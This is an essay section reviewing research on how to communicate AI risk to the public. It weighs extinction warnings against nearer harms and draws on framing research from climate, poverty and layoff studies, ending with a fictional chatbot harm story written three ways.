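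Competitive pressure makes efficacy especially important. If a news story reports only that every company must hurry because its rivals are hurrying, readers learn of a serious threat that nobody seems able to reduce. Explaining how a testing rule that binds every company would remove the reason to hurry gives readers grounds to think a response could work. Researchers have not tested whether such an explanation would make readers more willing to act.

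Tannenbaum and colleagues also found that messages recommending a one-time action had an average effect of 0.43, compared with 0.21 for messages recommending repeated action. So asking people to make a single call about a particular bill may be more realistic than asking them to campaign for years.

### The argument for talking about nearer harms

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should talk less about extinction and more about harms close to people's lives. Two of the paper's four authors work at the Seismic Foundation, which communicates with the public about AI. The others work at Blue State, a communications agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. All four therefore have a professional interest in the idea that better messages can change policy, though this interest doesn't explain why they would favour one message over another.

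Their main evidence is a message test in which messages about existential risk did worst. They also surveyed people in five countries and identified two groups, "Tech-Positive Urbanites" and "World Guardians", as especially receptive to messages about nearby harms and likely to take part in civic action.

The rest is inference: the psychological reasons given for the result, the assumption that people who respond to a message will later act on it, and the expectation that action over jobs and children will create "policy demand" for rules that also reduce larger risks.

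#### The psychological reasons

One proposed reason that messages about catastrophe may fail to persuade is that people push away thoughts of death. Tannenbaum and colleagues used 89 studies whose messages mentioned death to test three predictions from a theory about how people cope with such reminders, and found support for none of them. This avoidance may still matter for messages about extinction, but it is not a well-established obstacle to persuasion.

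There is better support for another reason, that people see no connection between extinction and their own lives. This closely resembles low susceptibility in Witte's model. In the combined studies, messages that stressed only the severity of a danger did not clearly change behaviour, but messages that also stressed the audience's own risk did.

#### From messages to action

A trial by Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, supports the low ranking of extinction. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 LessWrong post by a technology founder who is new to AI safety, describes the trial. The researchers randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI and then measured their willingness to act. On an index with a top score of 100, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14. More than a quarter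 of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

If the researchers scaled the index so that the most effective topic scored 100, it shows the order of the topics better than the size of the differences. Jobs also ranked differently in the two tests, near the top for Trippenbach and colleagues but well below environmental harm in the British trial. Extinction came last in both, but the results don't provide a stable list of topics that should replace it.

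The LessWrong post argues that protests show the same pattern. PauseAI, which campaigns against extinction risk, drew about 300 people to its largest protest, in London in February 2026. In the same period, a petition against a proposed data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project.

This comparison is weaker than it looks, because signing a petition takes much less effort than travelling to a march. The campaigns also differed in both efficacy and how close the harm was. A local authority can reject a data centre, and residents know whom to ask, whereas the marchers in London wanted something that would probably require agreement between several companies and governments. To separate the effects of efficacy and closeness, researchers could test a message about extinction that asks for one decision from a named official.

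#### From children's safety to larger risks

The last inference has the least support. The LessWrong post gives the example of Molly Russell, a British girl whose death a coroner attributed partly to "the negative effects of online content". Her father's campaign drew attention to Instagram's design, and Britain later passed the Online Safety Act, which covers much more than the kind of content she saw. The case is encouraging for this strategy, but it is one success, and the law still deals with online harm. The post calls the overlap between such rules and those needed for advanced AI its least proven claim.

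### What autumn 2026 adds

According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a Seismic Foundation survey found that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67 to 36 percent in two years. But polls from autumn 2026 suggest that the public can take such a danger seriously. Most respondents in Politico's poll saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, and most in Quinnipiac's wanted American companies to slow down or stop.

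Those polls used different questions and samples, so they don't show that the earlier decline reversed. They also measured opinion, while Trippenbach and colleagues make a claim about mobilisation, which could be right even if most Americans now worry about extinction.

No count of protests, petitions or calls to legislators after the September warnings has turned up, so it is hard to tell whether the worry led to action. The anecdotes are mixed. The counsellor in Detroit who sent Jacob Coxon's interview to her friends did something that took little effort, like the participants in the climate research who agreed to share a tip. The parents who approached a congressman at a hockey game did slightly more.

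Autumn 2026 was also a poor time to test extinction messages on their own, because the Hugging Face breach had just given people a real event to think about. Engagious's dial tests suggested that such an event makes the danger more believable. If so, campaigners could connect an extinction warning to the event instead of replacing the warning with a story about jobs.

### The argument for saying it plainly

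One argument for plain warnings is honesty. A researcher who mainly fears extinction but talks about jobs because that message tests better gives listeners a false idea of what the researcher believes, and they may feel deceived when they find out. Critics of the AI companies already suspect hidden motives behind the warnings, and deliberately changing the subject would give them better evidence.

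The remedies also differ. A company could adopt the age checks and parental controls that the Raines asked for and still race towards superintelligence, so a movement built around children's safety might win everything it asked for without reducing the larger danger. This is the best argument for plain warnings, because it applies even if the message tests are entirely accurate about what mobilises people.

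Public mobilisation may not be the only route to regulation either. The LessWrong post, which argues against leading with extinction in public, credits three people at the campaign group ControlAI with persuading more than a hundred British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures by talking about catastrophic risk. Legislators have staff, time for a longer conversation and the power to act on what they hear, so they have far more efficacy, in Witte's terms, than a television viewer.

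Plain warnings also seem to do less damage than critics fear. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that extinction headlines reduced concern about present harms, although *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this doesn't show how the headlines affect funding and regulators. After the Harvard event that Kestin and Soares studied, 96 percent of survey respondents agreed that existential risk from AI should be a global priority. But the audience had chosen to attend, so other people may respond differently.

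Journalists, unlike campaigners on either side, are supposed to inform readers whether or not anyone then acts. If a safety researcher says that AI could kill everyone, a reporter who writes only about jobs has left out the claim. The reporter can also say what the researcher wants done, who would have to agree to it, and what evidence there is that it would work. People living near French reactors wanted that kind of information in the 1980s, and readers can use it whether or not they accept the warning.

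## Research on other dangers: explaining harm that comes from a system

The harm from competitive pressure is harder to explain in a news story than extinction, because it builds up through many ordinary decisions instead of one frightening event. Researchers who study poverty, climate change and factory closures have tested several ways of explaining such harm. Reporters can describe a trend instead of one person, explain step by step how the harm happens, or name competition as its cause. The first two approaches have changed readers' minds in some experiments but not in others. Naming competition could lead readers to excuse the company that made the decision.

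### Why systemic harm makes a poor news story

Suppose two AI companies each test their products for eight weeks, and each shortens its tests by a week whenever the other launches first. After five cuts each, both test for three weeks. An editor would not have put any of those cuts on the front page. Each was a routine scheduling decision, and the manager who made it could truthfully say that the last product had caused no trouble.

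The victims are just as hard to identify. If the shorter tests doubled the rate of dangerous medical answers, from one in a million conversations to two, half of the patients who got such answers would have got them anyway, and no reporter could tell which half. The harm may also appear a year after the cut, after the manager has changed jobs. Firing the manager might not help, because a replacement would face the same pressure, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out about structural risks.

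Researchers describe similar problems with systemic risks in general. Schweizer (2021), in *Systemic risks*, traces these risks to tightly coupled systems, in which one failure can set off others and a small change that passes a tipping point can have a large effect. Her examples include financial crises and climate change. She adds that public awareness of such risks is often low compared with the damage they could do.

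In *The Systemic Risk Perspective*, Ortwin Renn (2022) argues that policymakers and the public are likely to pay too little attention to systemic risks. A theory he helped develop, the social amplification of risk, may explain why. According to the theory, people learn about most dangers from others, such as reporters, officials and friends, each of whom can make a danger seem larger or smaller when describing it.

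That is plausible, but the argument becomes circular if researchers call only overlooked dangers "systemic". Climate change is a systemic danger that has had decades of heavy coverage.

Renn recommends graphics and simulations that show how a systemic risk develops, and discussions in which the public helps decide how to respond. RIFS, a research institute in Potsdam, adds that experts from different disciplines and organisations should assess such risks together. A newsroom could build a simple simulation of AI competition fairly cheaply. Readers would set one company's testing time, see how its rival responded, and watch both schedules shrink. Renn's advice rests on argument rather than experiment, so a newsroom would need to test whether readers learned anything.

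### Iyengar's television experiments

Shanto Iyengar ran the best-known experiments on how news affects whom people blame. For *How Citizens Think about National Issues* (1989), he had people in Suffolk County, New York, fill in questionnaires before and after watching videotapes about poverty, racial inequality, crime or terrorism. He distinguished responsibility for causing a problem from responsibility for relieving it. These correspond to the cause and the remedy in Entman's definition of a frame, and people can assign them to different parties. Someone might blame an AI company for a harmful chatbot but expect the government to prevent similar harm.

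Iyengar compared episodic reports with thematic ones. Summarising his results, Springer and Harwood (2023) write that people who saw thematic coverage of crime, poverty and unemployment held societal factors responsible, such as failed government programmes or the state of the economy. People who saw episodic coverage of poverty were more likely to hold the poor responsible. Iyengar reports that episodic coverage of terrorism also led viewers to focus on private actors instead of governments. In his view, such news hides the connection between a problem and what political leaders did or failed to do about it.

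In *Is Anyone Responsible?* (1991), Iyengar found that 81 percent of American television networks' crime reports over six years were episodic, as was 74 percent of their terrorism coverage.

The effect depended on the issue. For unemployment, the usual example, the frame made little difference because viewers tended to blame the economy whichever kind of report they saw. One explanation is that a frame matters less when people already have a firm idea of the cause. If so, frames could matter a great deal for AI, since few people have a settled view of why a chatbot gives bad advice. But many Americans already distrust the leaders of AI companies and may blame the company however a reporter frames the story.

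It is also unclear whom readers of an episodic story about a chatbot would blame. If they judged the invented heart patient as Iyengar's viewers judged the poor, they would blame him for trusting a machine, which is close to OpenAI's argument about "misuse" in the Raine case. Critics of AI news expect readers to blame the chatbot or a careless engineer. Iyengar's experiments can't settle this, because poverty and terrorism involve no machine to blame.

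### Later experiments on episodes and trends

In 2011 Philip Solomon Hart tested a thematic and an episodic description of how climate change affects polar bears. People who read the thematic version supported climate policies more than those who read the episodic one. The framing did not affect readers' willingness to change their own behaviour. This is encouraging for thematic reports on AI, because most of the proposed remedies are policies and readers can do little individually.

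The strength of episodic stories is that they move people. In two experiments in Gross's *Framing Persuasive Appeals* (2008), people read a column arguing against mandatory minimum prison sentences, either in a thematic version or in one of two versions about a woman who had received a harsh sentence. The woman's story engaged readers' emotions more, and readers who felt sympathy or pity were more opposed to the law. But once Gross took those feelings into account, the thematic column was more persuasive. An episode may therefore persuade through sympathy while giving readers less of the argument. Another experiment also found that the relative strength of the two frames varied with readers' emotional reactions.

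Gross's episodic column made clear that a law had caused the woman's long sentence, so readers could sympathise with her and still see whom to ask for a change. A report about a poor person may leave viewers to guess why that person is poor. This difference matters for AI because it suggests that the problem with episodic news may lie more in often leaving out the decision that harmed someone than in describing only one person.

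Simmons (2019), then a doctoral student, expected thematic reports about a police shooting to make readers blame the officer and his superiors more, but his results were inconclusive. Readers' race and ideology significantly affected whom they blamed. His episodic version highlighted the officer's excellent credentials, while the thematic one highlighted racial differences between the police department and the community. Because the versions contained different facts, even a clear result would have been hard to attribute to the frame, a problem that Scheufele and Tewksbury see in framing studies generally.

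### Explaining how the harm comes about

A thematic report can describe a trend without explaining it. Michael Ranney and Dav Clark think people lack an explanation of global warming. For *Climate Change Conceptual Change* (2016), they surveyed 270 park visitors and community college students in San Diego about how it works. Although 80 percent accepted that the planet was warming, only 12 percent mentioned gases that trap heat in the atmosphere, and 74 percent wrongly named damage to the ozone layer as a major cause.

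People can thus believe in a danger without knowing what causes it, and this may be true of AI. Pollsters have asked whether AI might destroy humanity. They could also ask people to explain in their own words why a company would release a product before it had finished testing it.

Ranney and Clark wrote a 400-word explanation of how global warming works. Sunlight reaches the Earth as visible light, and its energy leaves as infrared light. Greenhouse gases absorb infrared light, so the energy escapes more slowly, and the planet warms when people add more of these gases. In an experiment with 126 students in California and Texas, the share who could explain the main parts of this process roughly doubled or tripled after they read the explanation, which took less than two minutes.

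The effect was much smaller on whether people accepted that warming is happening and that humans cause it. The table includes later tests from *Increasing People's Acceptance of Anthropogenic Climate Change with Scientific Facts* (Taube, Ranney and colleagues, 2023). All scores are on a scale from 1 to 9.

| Experiment | Participants | What they read or watched | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranney and Clark, Experiment 3 | 80 students | 400-word explanation | 6.20 before, 6.54 after, 6.44 about four days later |
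| Ranney and Clark, Experiment 4 | 38 online workers | 400-word explanation | 6.3 before, 6.6 after, 6.6 about five days later |
| Ranney and Clark, Experiment 6 | 38 online workers | Seven statistics, no explanation | 6.4 before, 6.8 after |
| Taube and colleagues, Study 2 | 178 people, mostly German speakers | 400-word explanation, or an unrelated text | 7.00 after the explanation, 6.97 after the unrelated text |
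| Taube and colleagues, Study 3 | 219 people, mostly German speakers | Video explaining warming, video on its consequences, or no video | Rose by 0.20, 0.21 and 0.03 |

A rise of 0.34 points is about 4 percent of the scale, similar to the effect of extinction headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments. The first three results in the table come from comparing the same people before and after, so some participants may have changed their answers because they guessed what the researchers hoped to find. The effect lasted several days, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

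Taube and colleagues' Study 2 is a better test of the text because it randomly assigned people to read the explanation or something unrelated. The explanation more than doubled knowledge scores, from 2.17 to 4.57 out of 9, but acceptance was almost the same in both groups. Given the sample size, the difference of 0.03 in acceptance has a 95 percent range from about −0.3 to nearly 0.4. That range just includes the rise of 0.34 that Ranney and Clark found, so this isn't quite a failure to replicate.

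In Study 3, people who watched the video on how warming works learned far more about it than people who watched the one on its consequences, but acceptance rose by the same amount in both groups. Neither rise differed reliably from the change among people who saw no video. In one of three experiments, however, Weber and Perkins (2020) found that a message explaining how warming works changed beliefs more than one about its consequences. The effect of understanding was larger among conservatives. Taube and colleagues also cite work from an unrelated laboratory, where an adapted version of Ranney and Clark's explanation increased the amount people would contribute to a climate cause, again most among conservatives.

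The result for these conservative readers is the most encouraging finding in this research for anyone trying to explain competitive pressure, because it suggests that a clear account of causes can persuade people who don't already agree. Ranney and Clark also found no sign that the explanation widened the gap between liberals and conservatives, although 38 people are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

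#### From physics to business decisions

The 400-word text explains a physical process that scientists agree on. An explanation of competitive pressure is about motives, which a company can deny, and it may be true of one launch but not the next. Even readers who accept that rivals generally push each other to hurry need evidence that this happened in a particular case.

Selective evidence can also mislead people. In their last experiment, Ranney and Clark showed students true but cherry-picked statistics, such as one about a slight cooling between 1940 and 1975, and the students' acceptance of global warming fell. A reporter could mislead readers about AI companies in the same way by reporting only the one shortened test found among twenty normal ones.

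News readers can also stop reading. In Taube and colleagues' final study, 269 Americans could choose a video of one to five minutes on how global warming works, or no video. They chose only about two minutes on average, even when the researchers had preselected the longest video. People who already cared about the environment tended to choose longer videos, though that result narrowly missed statistical significance. An explanation in the tenth paragraph of a news story will therefore mostly reach people who were already interested.

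### Naming competition as the cause

Research on the word "race" in climate coverage offers little guidance on using it for competition in AI, where it is the obvious word. The Conversation's *Communicating climate change* describes an experiment in which the psychologists Stephen Flusberg, Paul Thibodeau and Teenie Matlock gave 3,000 Americans versions of an invented news article that described a "war against" climate change, a "race against" it, or simply the issue of climate change. People who read about a war saw more urgency and risk than those who read about a race, and were more willing to save energy and other resources. It made no difference whether the article stressed near or distant goals.

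People who read the version without a metaphor tended to fall in between, so it is unclear how much "war" raised concern and how much "race" lowered it. The race metaphor also works differently for AI, because the runners compete with each other and hurrying may be the danger, whereas in a race against climate change everyone is on the same side and hurrying reduces the danger. Calling AI competition a war could increase urgency, but in Washington that would probably mean urgency to defeat China. Flusberg, Matlock and Thibodeau themselves warn, in *War metaphors in public discourse* (2018), against general claims that war metaphors help or harm, because the effect depends on context.

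Research on layoffs is more relevant to harm that comes from a system. When a factory closes, reporters often give a reason, such as foreign competition, costly government policies or changing markets. *Framing Layoffs* (Brutger and Guisinger, 2021) argues that these explanations change whom the public holds responsible and which policies it wants.

Supporters of a testing rule for every AI company would want readers to hold the government responsible for the lack of one, since only a government can impose it. But naming a rival could also make readers too lenient toward an executive who overruled the testers, which is Rohin Shah's worry about structural explanations. And readers who blame foreign competition may ask the government to protect the domestic company. In AI, they might demand subsidies or looser rules, rather than a minimum testing period, in order to beat China.

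### One chatbot story, written three ways

The invented story about the heart patient shows what these findings could mean for a reporter. All three versions below are fictional. The first is an episode:

> A 61-year-old man spent four days in hospital after a chatbot told him to stop taking his heart pills. "It sounded so sure," he said. The company has apologised and promised a stricter filter.

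The second describes a trend:

> Hospitals treated 46 people last year who had changed their medication on a chatbot's advice, up from 11 the year before. The chatbots came from five companies. No law requires companies to test medical answers before launch.

The third starts with the patient and follows the causes back to the release decision and the rivalry behind it:

> A 61-year-old man spent four days in hospital after a chatbot told him to stop taking his heart pills. The chatbot's maker had planned eight weeks of tests but stopped after three, according to an internal schedule, because a rival was about to launch. The rival cut its tests too. Both companies would be better off if they both tested longer, but a company that waits alone loses customers to the other. So both release early, and patients get advice from products that neither company has tested properly. Heart specialists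 want a law that sets the same minimum test for every company.

Iyengar's results on poverty and Hart's on polar bears support reporting the trend instead of a single episode. Readers of the trend story may be less inclined to blame the patient and more inclined to support a law. But the story leaves out the patient's voice, which might have moved them, and that is a real loss if Gross is right about sympathy. The trend story also doesn't explain the increase. Readers could conclude that five companies employ careless engineers, or that more people now use chatbots, and either could be true.

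The causal story still features the patient, as Gross's column featured the woman in prison, and adds the decision that put him at risk. Gross's experiments give some reason to think that an episode with a clear institutional cause can persuade, and Weber and Perkins's result gives some reason to explain how the harm came about. The two sentences on why both companies hurry are 35 words long, the same length as Ranney and Clark's short explanation of warming, so lack of space is not a good reason to leave them out. Taube and colleagues' results suggest that readers would understand the cause better without necessarily becoming more worried, which would be a success for a reporter.

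Adding the rivalry is the riskiest change. If Brutger and Guisinger are right about layoffs, it could change whom readers blame, but a factory closure is very different from a shortened safety test. No published experiment appears to have tested this change in a story about AI. The last sentence, about the law, is based on the research on efficacy, but its effect in a story about rivalry between AI companies is also unknown.

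Readers who change their minds after the causal story may be responding reasonably. In a review of framing research, Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) ask whether framing effects threaten people's autonomy or are a rational response to differences in wording. Here the versions also differ in their facts, and readers have good reason to think worse of a company that shortened a test.

A reporter could also combine the causal story with the numbers from the trend story. Ranney and Clark taught 63 high-school students how global warming works in three short lessons, and about half of them also learned six key statistics about it. After 34 days, the students who learned the statistics retained more than twice as much of their new understanding of the process as the others. The 46 hospital cases might similarly help readers remember the causal story, and would show them that the patient's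 case was not the only one.
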